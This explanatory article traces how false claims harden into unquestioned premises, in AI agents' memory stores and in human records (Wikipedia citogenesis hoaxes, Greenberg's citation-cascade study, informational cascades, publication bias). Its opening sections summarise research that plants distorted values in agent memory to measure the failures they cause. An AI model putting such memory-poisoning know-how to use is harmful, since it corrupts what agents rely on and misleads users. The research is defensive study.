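# How errors become unquestioned premises in knowledge that machines accumulate

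## What does it mean for an error to become a premise?

A premise is a claim that other conclusions rely on and that nobody checks again at the moment of use. All reasoning needs premises. An engineer designing a bridge looks up the strength of steel in a table instead of measuring it, and the table is nearly always right. An error becomes a premise when a false statement gets the same treatment. It enters an encyclopaedia, a scientific literature or a computer's files, spreads until nobody can say where it began, and comes to support other claims. Such an error can be called "hardened". People have produced hardened errors for as long as they have kept written records. Some AI systems now keep long-term notes on their own work, and researchers have started to look for the same process there.

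### Models, agents and memory stores

A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text. It takes in a passage of text (the prompt) and produces a reply, but on its own it keeps nothing from one exchange to the next. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, calls such a model stateless and reserves the word "agent" for a system that also has a goal, a memory and a way of acting on its surroundings. In the systems discussed here, an agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web search or a command line and acting on the results.

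An agent's memory store is the set of records that it keeps outside the model and consults in later tasks, such as logs of what it did, facts about a user, summaries and rules of thumb. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a loop of writing, managing and reading these records, where managing can include summarising, merging duplicates and deleting. According to *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory affects the agent only through these reads and writes, without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Ordinary document search, by contrast, typically reads from a fixed collection and writes nothing back, as *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) points out. A system that only reads can repeat errors already in its collection, but an agent with a memory store can also add new ones.

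A store of records soon grows too large for a model to read at once. Retrieval selects a few records and gives them to the model for the current task, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026) therefore uses separate symbols for the whole repository and the retrieved part. A common method turns each record into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and fetches the records nearest to the current task. Du notes that this kind of index can find what is most similar but cannot identify what caused what. A record's nearness to the task is also unrelated to whether the record is true. Because copies of a note lie close to one another, a search that finds one will tend to find the rest.

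### A mistake on file and a mistake in use

Suppose an agent maintains a company's software. A large upload to the payments service fails because the network drops for a minute, but the agent notes that the service rejects files over one megabyte. The note is false, though it does no harm if nobody sends a large file again. It becomes a premise if the agent reads it the next week and, relying on it, writes code that splits every file into pieces.

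Many stored errors stay harmless or become so. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 144 conversations, replaced one correct reply in each with a matched wrong one, and tracked the wrong statement's influence on two small models over the later turns. That influence generally faded as the conversation went on. Some errors disappeared from the models' ordinary replies, but a direct question could still bring them out.

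When a task does call on a bad record, the record can cause failures. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment on 20 scenes, using one model that handles both images and text, in which the researchers planted distorted values in memory. The distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over the control, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the tainted record as evidence. Four in five distortions were still in memory when the dialogue ended. But errors do the most harm when no other available evidence contradicts them. Distracting the retrieval step, which leaves the stored records intact, produced no observed rise in failures.

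### Three marks of a hardened error

An error has become a premise when its origin is no longer visible, when copies of it pass for independent support, and when people or agents have drawn conclusions from it that make it hard to remove. These conditions come in degrees and can occur separately, though the worst cases combine all three. Thousands of calculations may depend on a misprint in a famous table of constants, for example, while everyone knows which edition introduced it. That error is laborious to correct but still easy to diagnose.

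A claim can lose its provenance, the record of where it came from and which steps it passed through. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, observe that if an agent stores a memory without its source and the changes made to it, a later check can inspect only the surface of the text. The note about the payments service reads like a finding. A reader would doubt it on learning that one upload failed once and nobody looked into the cause, but summaries tend to leave out such details. Du calls this loss "summarization drift", in which each round of compression discards rare details, and after several rounds a tidy, generic version is left. Foster makes the related point that a first-hand observation deserves different treatment from a claim by an untrusted agent. An agent can treat them differently only if the store has recorded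 which is which.

Provenance also helps to distinguish influence from justification, which are easy to confuse. A record can influence a decision without giving any reason for it. In the terms Wang, Zhang and their co-authors use, a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. A log of the notes an agent read before it acted therefore shows influence, but not whether any of those notes justified the action.

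An error becomes harder to remove as it gains dependent conclusions, which are claims derived from it that may be wrong if it is wrong. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that infer general rules from their own past runs and store the rules for later. Deleting a faulty rule does not revise the records of runs the agent carried out under it, or remove newer rules the agent drew from those records. The researchers distinguish error propagation, where an agent retrieves the bad rule and follows it, from error reproduction, where the agent infers the same mistake again from behaviour that the old rule had shaped. In the payments example, somebody deletes the note but the file-cutting code remains. The next agent to read that code reasonably concludes that large files are a problem and writes the note again. The evidence for reproduction is so far only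 suggestive, because the experiments found associations between earlier and later rules but did not prove that one produced the other.

### Five sources, or one source five times

Evidence independently supports a claim when it does not trace back to the same origin as the other evidence for that claim. We can calculate how much this independence matters.

If a reader thinks a yes-or-no claim is as likely to be true as false, the prior odds are 1 to 1. The reader then hears a source affirm the claim. This source is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, so it affirms a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2. Its affirmation is therefore 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the prior odds by 4, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

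Now five sources affirm the claim. If each looked into the matter separately, and each makes its own mistakes, every one of them multiplies the odds by 4:

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, or about 99.9%.

If the other four sources copied the first without checking, they would have affirmed whatever it affirmed. Their statements are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so each multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them at 4 to 1. When the claim is false, five independent sources will all affirm it one time in 3,125, while one source and four copyists will all affirm it one time in five.

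A reader who has only the five statements cannot tell which situation this is. The statements can be the same, word for word, in both. Any rule that works from the statements alone must then give the same answer in both, while the correct answers differ by a factor of 256, so the rule is badly wrong in at least one of them. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves a general version of this result. (A "Sybil", in computer security, is one participant posing as many.)

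Wording is an unreliable guide to whether reports share a source, because a copyist can rephrase and two witnesses can independently write nearly the same sentence. Bara tested this with more than 20,000 calls to a language-model agent that wrote and extracted reports from synthetic documents. One filter estimated the number of sources by grouping similar reports. Its average count shifted by 1.425 when only the presentation changed, but by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero, when the true number of sources changed fourfold. In another part of the study, a method that assumed reports were independent combined between 1 and 32 reports from a single document. The truth fell within the method's stated range of uncertainty 94% of the time with one report but 26% of the time with 32, because the method became far more confident as reports were added, even though they contained no new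 evidence.

The 4-to-1 figure assumes blind copying, but some repetition is more selective. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that opinions which are not independent can sometimes add support, and that this affects how people should treat rumours. If an editor reprints 90% of true reports and 45% of false ones, reprinting a story doubles the odds that it is true, even though every word is copied. Repetition adds support when the person repeating the claim would have been less likely to repeat it had it been false.

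Agreeing reports can fall anywhere on a range between copies and separate investigations. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. They are worth three if their errors are independent, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at full correlation. The researchers then gave language models similar problems, with prompts that disclosed which reports shared a source and how strongly they depended on it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three fully dependent reports the weight of about 2.9 independent ones. So strong models can weight reports correctly when they are told how the reports depend on each other, but a memory store that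 has lost its provenance can't supply that information.

Some models count copies of a report as confirmation even when told that the copies share one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) showed four older models false claims about invented people. With one news report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. A note explaining that all the reports came from one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance with the same three copies from 76% to zero. Such copies are common in the news. Metales and her co-authors linked 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English articles to a near-copy at another outlet, and they regard that as a lower bound. To avoid counting copies as confirmation, newsrooms have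 long had a rule requiring two independent sources.

Asking a second model for its opinion only partly solves the problem, because separate models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. By a textbook formula for correlated, normally distributed errors, ten such judges would be worth about three and a half independent ones. Yes-or-no verdicts are not normally distributed, so this figure is a rough guide at best, but it suggests that a unanimous panel can provide much less evidence than its size implies.

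### Why human records bear on machine memory

Experiments on errors in agents' memories are mostly from 2026 and mostly use synthetic data over short runs. The human record is much longer, and much of it is public and dated, so a historian can follow a single error from its first appearance through its copies to the work that relied on it. In citogenesis, for example, a printed publication repeats an unsourced Wikipedia statement and is then cited as its source. Authors may also keep citing a paper after its retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of the paper. Like an agent, the readers in these cases meet a claim away from its origin, have other work to do, and cannot check everything. The odds that a copied claim is true are the same whether a newspaper or a program copied it. Human subjects also systematically double-counted information from a common source in experiments by Enke and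 Zimmermann, which Bara cites.

The speed at which errors spread among people is a poor guide to how fast they spread among machines, even if the steps are alike. A scientific paper may wait months for its first citation, while an agent can write a note and read it back within minutes. A system of agents can also turn one document into dozens of summaries, critiques and translations with little effort. An error that would take years to become accepted in the scientific literature might become accepted among agents in an afternoon.

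Errors are also easier to correct in an agent's memory than in print, because the agent's operator can search and edit the memory store, while nobody can recall every copy of a newspaper. When Xiao and colleagues restored the corrupted memory, they removed 70.2% of the error that remained in their conversations. The wrong reply had also steered the follow-up questions off course. Correcting only those questions removed 27.5% of the error, and doing both removed 98.3%.

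## How does a false statement on Wikipedia acquire a genuine source?

Anyone can edit most of Wikipedia, so anyone can add a false statement to it. *Citogenesis*, a 2011 strip from Randall Munroe's web comic xkcd, shows how such a statement can acquire a real citation. The title, a pun on "cytogenesis" (the formation of cells), has become the usual name for this circular process.

### The four steps

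Munroe's example is an invented claim that Steven Chu, a physicist who was then the US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key on computer keyboards as a college project. In the transcript in *978*, from the reader-written guide explain xkcd, a user first adds the claim to Wikipedia without a source. A writer in a hurry then consults Wikipedia for a summary of Chu and mentions the key in a news story. Surprised readers look up the claim and flag it for review, and a passing editor searches the web, finds the news story and cites it. More careful writers see the footnote and repeat the claim, and their articles become further citations.

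The footnotes at the end are genuine in that the cited publications exist and contain the claim. A reader who counts them mistakes one source and several copies of it for independent sources.

A false statement can spread from Wikipedia to newspapers in less than a day. On the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister in February 2009, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to his ten given names on the German Wikipedia. Many major newspapers printed the extra name the next day, according to explain xkcd. Editors then cited those newspapers to argue for keeping it, according to Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents.

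### Why each participant may be following the rules

The editor who adds the citation is the easiest to excuse. According to *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025), Wikipedia requires a reliable source for any statement that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. Editors mark missing sources with a "citation needed" tag, and in June 2025 more than 604,000 pages had at least one. An editor who responds to a tag by citing a newspaper article is following the rules, because Wikipedia's guideline, quoted in *Finding News Citations for Wikipedia* (2017), treats reporting from established news outlets as generally reliable for facts. The editor usually can't see where the journalist got the fact, because news stories rarely have footnotes.

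According to a 2013 opinion piece in The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, editors often remove or tag unsourced statements quickly but very rarely check a newly added reference. A footnote therefore makes a claim look better supported and makes editors less likely to scrutinise it. *Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019), a review of deception on the site, rates Wikipedia's vulnerability to circular reporting as high.

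Later writers who repeat a false statement from a news article have a published source, which is all that most of their editors would ask for. The journalist who copied it from Wikipedia has a weaker excuse, since Wikipedia itself discourages people from citing it. But the copied detail is usually small, and Wikipedia is usually right about small details. El Louadi points to a 2005 comparison that found about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Even the user who first added the false statement may have meant no harm. From 2009 to 2019, Wikipedia gave the wrong launch year for a Casio watch, and the BBC, the *Guardian* and Bloomberg all repeated it.

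### Alan MacMasters and the toaster

On 6 February 2012 a lecturer warned a class of British students not to use Wikipedia as a source, and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* (2022) reports that one student, Alex, replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, who was sitting beside him, and added that the toaster was invented in Edinburgh in 1893. None of them knew who had really invented it. The *Daily Mirror* soon included MacMasters's toaster in a list of British inventions. In February 2013 Alex created a separate biography of MacMasters, at first a couple of sentences long, and illustrated it with a photograph of himself that he had edited to look Victorian.

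In Munroe's strip a stranger adds the citation in good faith, but here the hoaxer added it himself. Over time he wrote "more and more ridiculous things" into the biography, various media repeated them, and he cited their reports. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish government website presented the toaster as proof of national inventiveness. In 2018 the Bank of England put MacMasters on a list of 989 eligible candidates for the £50 note, but dropped him after further checks.

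The hoax was discovered through a doctored photograph rather than the footnotes. In July 2022 Adam, a 15-year-old at a school in Kent, thought the photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit, though he did not yet suspect that the man was fictional. His post reached a forum of Wikipedia's critics and, through it, Wikipedia's editors, who nominated the article for deletion in less than 24 hours. The claim had lasted ten years and five months. It might have lasted longer if, like most false statements, it had come without a doctored photograph.

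### Malcolm Thornhill and the cardboard box

According to Wikipedia's *Talk:Cardboard box*, the discussion page for its article on cardboard boxes, somebody opened an account on 26 January 2007, used it for one day, and added "Sir Malcolm Thornhill" to the article as the maker of the first cardboard box in 1817. The date already had a footnote, which then appeared to support the name too. An editor caught the claim within a year, but people were still trying to restore it more than a decade later.

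By 12 January 2008 an editor called Dicklyon had searched for a source, found none and removed the name. At least four other editors put it back. One of them argued that the claim was more likely to be true because it had been on Wikipedia for so long and so many people had restored it. Dicklyon replied that the passage of time added nothing, since the footnote had never supported the name. His list of accounts and network addresses that promoted Thornhill or vandalised his user page eventually grew to 23 entries, the last from 2021.

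Meanwhile, two books published in 2009 had credited Thornhill. In May 2016 an editor with a new account cited one of them, *1001 Inventions That Changed the World*, in the article. Dicklyon removed the citation in December, then obtained the book and found that it did name Thornhill, with the 1817 date. He concluded that the book's mention of him had "almost certainly" come from Wikipedia, because he could find no earlier source. Neither book gives a source for the name, but other evidence fits his inference. In 2023 people who described themselves as former pupils wrote that Thornhill was a computing teacher at their school, and that the edit began as a joke or a lesson about trusting Wikipedia. A 1967 history of packaging connects the 1817 date with a London firm, M. Treverton & Son.

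After editors deleted the name from Wikipedia, it remained in the books and hundreds of web pages that had repeated it. In 2020 Fone, in *Curious Questions*, a column in the magazine *Country Life*, credited "Sir Malcolm Thornhill" with making cardboard boxes in 1817. Gizmodo also mentioned Thornhill, but noted that there was "scant evidence" of who he was. An editor who finds one of these pages can cite it in good faith and restore the claim to Wikipedia, where others can copy it again. To prevent that, somebody has to remember that editors rejected the claim, and why. For cardboard boxes, one persistent volunteer did most of this, using a discussion page.

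Even the person who made up a claim may be unable to withdraw it. In 2009 an anonymous user of the German Wikipedia wrote that Berliners called Karl-Marx-Allee, a boulevard lined with tiled buildings, "Stalin's bathroom". Several publications repeated the joke. According to Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents, when the author tried to remove the joke, other editors restored it because it now had reliable citations. The author, a journalist, eventually admitted in print to making it up.

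The list itself has had the same problem. In 2021 somebody added a false middle name for Thornhill, "Augustus", to the entry about the hoax, and it stayed there until Dicklyon noticed it at the start of 2023.

### Looking for an earlier source

Wikipedia gives its editors a test for a suspicious citation. They use a tool that searches the article's past versions to find when the statement first appeared, then look for a supporting source from before that date, since an earlier source could not have copied the statement from the article.

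The Wikipedia article on the comedian Dave Gorman falsely said that he had once taken a break from stand-up to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim. After he mentioned this on Twitter, somebody deleted the sentence, but within days somebody else restored it, citing a newspaper, the *Northern Echo*. An editor on the discussion page for Wikipedia's list of incidents dated the original insertion to January 2014 and the newspaper article to September 2014, and found nothing earlier.

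If an editor finds a source older than the edit, the claim did not begin with that edit, though it may still be false. Finding no such source is less conclusive, because the claim may have begun on Wikipedia or the right book may never have been scanned. Gorman's case is well established because he could say himself that the trip never happened.

The test requires the dates of both the Wikipedia edit and the outside source. Wikipedia keeps the past versions of each article with the time of every change, and an AI agent's memory store would need a similar history before anyone could run the test on it. Many web pages, however, have no date. One editor looked into a claim about where the actor Roger Moore had studied, which a student had allegedly invented in April 2007. Several pages repeated the claim. None of the dated pages was older than the edit, but the undated ones might have been.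 Web archives help a little, because an archived copy proves that a page existed by a certain day, though the page may be much older.

A source can predate a statement in one Wikipedia article and still derive from an earlier article in another language. "Crystallogen" is a name for the group of chemical elements that includes carbon and silicon. An editor who had helped to spread the word in 2012 later looked for earlier uses and found a single patent from 2009–2010. Although the patent predates 2012, it may still derive from Wikipedia, because an anonymous user had created an article under the French form of the name on the French Wikipedia in January 2006, and the organisation that held the patent had a French name. A search for independent sources therefore has to start from the earliest Wikipedia version in any language, which the history of one article won't show.

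An intermediate copy can also hide the fact that a claim came from Wikipedia. In 2012 someone added an invented Albanian aubergine festival, Ysolo, to Wikipedia's list of harvest festivals, and a blog seems to have copied it in 2013. Scientists naming features on the dwarf planet Ceres after harvests then called a mountain Ysolo Mons. The official record cited a website and didn't mention Wikipedia. A reader, Mark Dominus, traced the name back and reported it, and in December 2016 the US Geological Survey renamed the mountain "to correct an error".

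An invented claim can later become true. A prankster named the Pringles mascot "Julius" on Wikipedia in 2006, and the company later adopted the name in its marketing. The test would correctly trace the name to an unsourced edit, even though the name is now accurate.

### Wikipedia in scholarly journals

Academic papers can also be the outside source in the loop. A 2011 article in a Serbian medical journal credited Christopher Cundell and Carlos McCartney with devising the quality-adjusted life year, a measure that health economists use to compare treatments. Both names had been on Wikipedia long before, along with a third supposed inventor, Toni Morgan, whose name is an anagram of "giant moron". A Wikipedia editor later cited the article as the source for the claim.

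Open citations of Wikipedia are easier to count. *References that anyone can edit* (Bould, Hladkowicz and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2014) reported a February 2012 search of the health science literature that found 2,049 citations of Wikipedia in 1,433 articles from 1,008 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and the *BMJ*. Most dated from after December 2010. More than half supported definitions or descriptions, and 97, or 4.8%, were used in place of an original research study. The articles were a small minority of those the journals published, and the researchers had no evidence that the citations had done harm. A literature review, *Scholarly use of social media and altmetrics* (2016), also described citations of Wikipedia in journals as increasing. These counts are old, so they are better evidence about the early 2010s than about current practice.

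They also miss uncited copying, which matters most for citogenesis. Scientists often read Wikipedia without citing it, and vocabulary from its articles turns up in their papers, according to a report in Slashdot's *Wikipedia Has Become a Science Reference Source*. A paper that borrows a fact this way looks like an independent source because it doesn't show readers that the fact came from Wikipedia.

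### What the known cases can't measure

A 2022 copy of Wikipedia's list of citogenesis incidents has 43 numbered entries. The list includes only cases that somebody caught, so it can't be used to estimate how often false statements acquire sources. Some entries are not complete loops. One editor on Wikipedia's discussion page suspected that most were hoaxes that outside publications had repeated, without anyone then citing those publications on Wikipedia.

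The list probably over-represents jokes, because a joke has an author who may confess and often contains a detail absurd enough to make a reader suspicious. A plausible wrong date has no such author or detail. Annie Rauwerda, who patrols Wikipedia for vandalism, wrote in Inverse's *A long-running Wikipedia hoax and the problem of circular reporting* (2022) that the prevalence of citogenesis is "practically impossible to know". Even a rough estimate would require drawing a random sample of cited statements and looking for an earlier source for each.

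## How do citations turn a conjecture into an accepted fact?

A scientific paper lists its sources, so a reader can in principle trace any of its claims back to the experiment behind it. Few readers have time to do this, so a claim can gain authority from papers that cite it without adding evidence, a process known as a citation cascade.

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such case in detail. The claim was that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, which then injures the fibres. Researchers had already linked this protein to brain damage in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles presented the claim as likely or established, and it influenced research and treatment trials.

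### One claim in 242 papers

Greenberg, a neurologist, searched the medical index PubMed for papers up to October 2007 on whether beta amyloid or the molecules it comes from are abnormally present in these patients' muscle, and found 242 in English. He copied out every statement about the claim and noted the papers cited for it. Of the 675 citations, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

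He also counted citation paths, the chains of references that lead from one paper to another. If a review cites four experiments and ten later papers cite the review, those 14 citations create 40 two-step chains from the later papers to the experiments. Because chains multiply this way, the network had 220,553 supportive paths and only 28 critical ones. The number of supportive paths is a count of the routes that lead a reader to the claim, not a measure of the evidence for it.

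The evidence was thin. The four most authoritative experimental papers all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. They didn't say how many muscle fibres were affected, and their reagents could not reliably distinguish beta amyloid from its precursor.

Six other experimental papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. In two more, the laboratory that produced the supportive papers showed that two of the related molecules also appear in regenerating muscle in other diseases, so they were not specific to this one. All this evidence had been in print for 12 years when Greenberg did his search.

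### Bias, amplification and invention

Greenberg calls the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim "citation bias". The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the experimental evidence and the six contrary papers received 6%, or about 50 citations per paper against two. Authors left out the contrary results, though nobody had published a rebuttal of them. Even the scientists who had produced some of these results left them out. One of that laboratory's papers reported that invading immune cells make beta amyloid in several muscle diseases. Its authors never cited this result, though they cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

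Such omissions can be accidental. In a published lecture, *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language describes regularly citing three twin studies that agreed. For a year or two she forgot to mention a fourth that disagreed, although she had worked with its authors and knew the result well.

"Amplification" is the growth of support through papers that contain no data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold and supportive paths 777-fold. Of all paths, 63% ran through one review article, and 95% ran through four reviews by a single research group. A reader who started from those reviews would reach the supportive experiments and probably miss the contrary ones. When Greenberg ran a simulation in which the supportive statements also acknowledged the contrary findings, five of the six neglected papers became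 "authorities" under the kind of link-counting method that search engines use to rank web pages.

Greenberg uses "invention" to mean the creation of a fact through citation. One experimental paper suggested that deposits of beta amyloid "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it as support for the unhedged statement that the deposits come before other damage, though no experiment had settled the question in the meantime. Some version of this statement appeared in 27 papers, supported by 37 citations, nine of which were to papers that did not discuss the order of events.

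In three papers, other authors cited an experiment as confirmation of the claim, although its results pointed the other way. The experiment had found no beta amyloid or precursor in three of five patients, and had found it in only a few fibres in the other two. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive citation paths.

The same habits appeared in grant applications. Greenberg asked the US National Institutes of Health for 27 funded applications and received nine. Eight of them contained citation bias or invention. Of their 23 citations to experimental data, 20 went to the supportive papers, two presented a contrary paper as support, and one cited contrary evidence accurately. Some applicants used an invented fact to justify the proposed study. The nine applications seemed to be the most relevant of the 27, so they are not a random sample. Nobody knows whether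 more balanced applications would have been funded.

### How typical is this case?

Greenberg studied one claim, which he chose for its importance to patients. His study therefore shows how a citation cascade can work but not how often one happens. He also did not test the claim experimentally.

Researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a citation network built from 51 studies of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but an article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two figures, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, looking for citation chains that ended in a document that gave no source for the figure or did not contain it. These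 cases were not chosen at random from the literature either.

Broader surveys suggest that citation bias is common but usually milder than in Greenberg's network, where the ratio of citations per paper was more than 20. In *Citation bias*, Gøtzsche describes a 2017 review of 52 studies from various disciplines. Articles whose conclusions supported their authors' hypothesis received 2.7 times as many citations as others, and the number of citations was unrelated to the quality of the research. Bias can also favor unsupportive results. Reviews of pneumococcal vaccines were twice as likely to cite an unsupportive trial as a supportive one, perhaps because the unsupportive trials were newer.

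### A five-sentence letter

In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a letter reporting a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. The letter was five sentences long (Becker and Fiellin, *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, 2017). In 2017 Leung and colleagues analyzed in the same journal how later authors had used the letter, and counted 608 citations. Eleven other letters from the same weeks had a median of 11 citations, according to Consumerist's *These 101 Words May Have Pushed Opioids Into Dangerous Popularity* (2017).

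The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reports that about 72% of the works citing the letter used it as evidence that addiction is rare, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. This omission matters because doctors were increasingly prescribing opioids to people with chronic pain, who took them at home with much less supervision. One nurse practitioner wrote that pain patients with no history of drug abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". The letter may have been accurate about its own patients, but authors who left out the hospital setting presented it as evidence about patients in general.

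Citations of the letter more than doubled in 1996, the year the opioid OxyContin came on the market. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told reporters that the letter had helped manufacturers persuade front-line doctors, according to CBS News. Becker and Fiellin think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on medical care. The citation counts can't settle this because they don't show why doctors prescribed opioids. The journal has since attached a warning that authors have "heavily and uncritically" cited the letter.

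A related idea spread with even less evidence. "Pseudoaddiction", a term from 1989, is the idea that patients who seem addicted to opioids may be asking for more because doctors have undertreated their pain. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found 224 articles that had discussed it by 2014. Only 18 contributed to the idea or questioned it, using anecdote or theory, and none tested it empirically.

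### Citing without reading

The letter is five sentences long and takes under a minute to read, so some authors who left out the hospital setting had perhaps never seen it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in references to estimate how often people cite papers they have not read. Two authors who independently mistype a four-digit page number will rarely produce the same wrong number, so a repeated misprint suggests that one author copied the reference from another.

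Simkin and Roychowdhury's main example was a famous 1973 physics paper with 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times, so at least 151 of the 196 authors had probably copied the citation. If the other 45 had all consulted the original, readers would make up 45/196, or 23%, but some of them may have introduced a new misprint while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model that allows for this and estimated 22%, or 17% after accounting for how misprints accumulate over time. They conclude that about 20% of citers read the original.

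Simkin and Roychowdhury's generous definition of a reader includes anyone who took the reference from the original or from a trusted database, even without reading further. But an author may read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from somebody else's list. They consider this rare, partly because copying a reference by hand saved little effort before the internet. That argument is weaker now that software can import references whole.

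Earlier evidence is mixed. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a sample in which 34 of 148 papers (23%) repeated an error from a well-known book. In another sample, six out of seven did. Simkin and Roychowdhury suspect that many authors in the larger sample copied from a third source, which would make 23% too low. The true share of copiers is uncertain.

### Why following others can be reasonable

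People who accept a claim without checking it may be reasoning well. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that a group of sensible people can still settle on the wrong answer. An informational cascade begins when a person's best option is to follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

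Suppose scientists decide, one after another, whether to accept a claim that is equally likely to be true or false. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They can see earlier decisions but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two sides evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the claim is false. The first scientist follows her own evidence, so she wrongly accepts the claim with probability 1/3. The second sees her accept it. If his evidence also favours the claim (probability 1/3), he accepts it. If his evidence goes against the claim (probability 2/3), it balances her acceptance, and he accepts the claim half the time. He therefore accepts after her mistake with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, and the chance that both accept is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The same reasoning gives a chance of 5/9 that both correctly reject the claim, and 2/9 that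 they disagree.

If the first two scientists accept the claim, the third should too. The probability that both accept is 5/9 if the claim is true and 2/9 if it is false, so their acceptances raise the odds in its favour from even to 2.5 to 1. If the third scientist's own evidence is contrary, it halves those odds to 1.25 to 1, which still favours the claim. She therefore accepts whatever her evidence shows, so her decision gives the fourth scientist no new information. The fourth and everyone after that are then in the same position as the third.

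If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third scientist starts afresh. The group therefore ends in the wrong cascade with probability

(2/9) ÷ (2/9 + 5/9) = 2/7, or about 29%,

which is also what the general formula of Bikhchandani and colleagues gives. A lone scientist who relied on her own evidence would be wrong 33% of the time. A million people in a cascade are thus only slightly more reliable than one person. If 101 scientists instead voted on their own evidence without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

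Cascades should be fragile, because everyone in them relies on the evidence of the first few people. A single public result, even one slightly weaker than one person's private evidence, can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect for 1,000 people whose evidence is right 75% of the time. With no public results, the group settles on the right answer 81% of the time. One public result on average raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

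The contrary results on beta amyloid were public too, but the belief persisted. In the model everybody hears a public result, whereas many researchers writing about myositis may never have heard of the contrary papers, because no review mentioned them. Greenberg says only that the belief was "possibly" an information cascade. He adds that scientists have other reasons to repeat an accepted claim, since doing so can help them publish and win grants. Unlike the people in the model, scientists can also read the evidence behind earlier conclusions. The model fits best when they don't, for instance when they rely on a review or copy a reference.

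This does not mean scientists should recheck everything. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that very few people have examined the evidence that the Earth is round, and that even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory. Citing a consensus is usually sound when many people reached it independently, but a citation count alone does not show whether they did.

### Results that never reach print

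A claim can also become accepted because the evidence against it stays unpublished. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim repeatedly. Readers update their belief after each published result, without allowing for unpublished ones, until they are confident enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

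Take tests that wrongly support a false claim 5% of the time and miss a true one 40% of the time. A positive result is 0.6/0.05 = 12 times as likely if the claim is true, so readers multiply their odds by 12. After a negative result they multiply them by 0.4/0.95, or about 0.421. If the claim is false, 100 tests will on average give 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. Suppose journals publish every positive result but only one negative result in ten. The readers' odds then change by a factor of about

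12⁵ × 0.421⁹·⁵ ≈ 67.

A reader who began at even odds would now be about 98.5% sure of the false claim, although most of the published results are negative. If journals print one negative result in five, the factor becomes 12⁵ × 0.421¹⁹, and the odds fall to about 1/55 of their starting value. Nissen and colleagues find a similar threshold. With these error rates and a strict standard of proof, a false claim is likely to become accepted unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published.

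Actual publication rates can be lower than that. Nissen and colleagues cite a 2008 analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative. They presented another five of the negative trials as positive.

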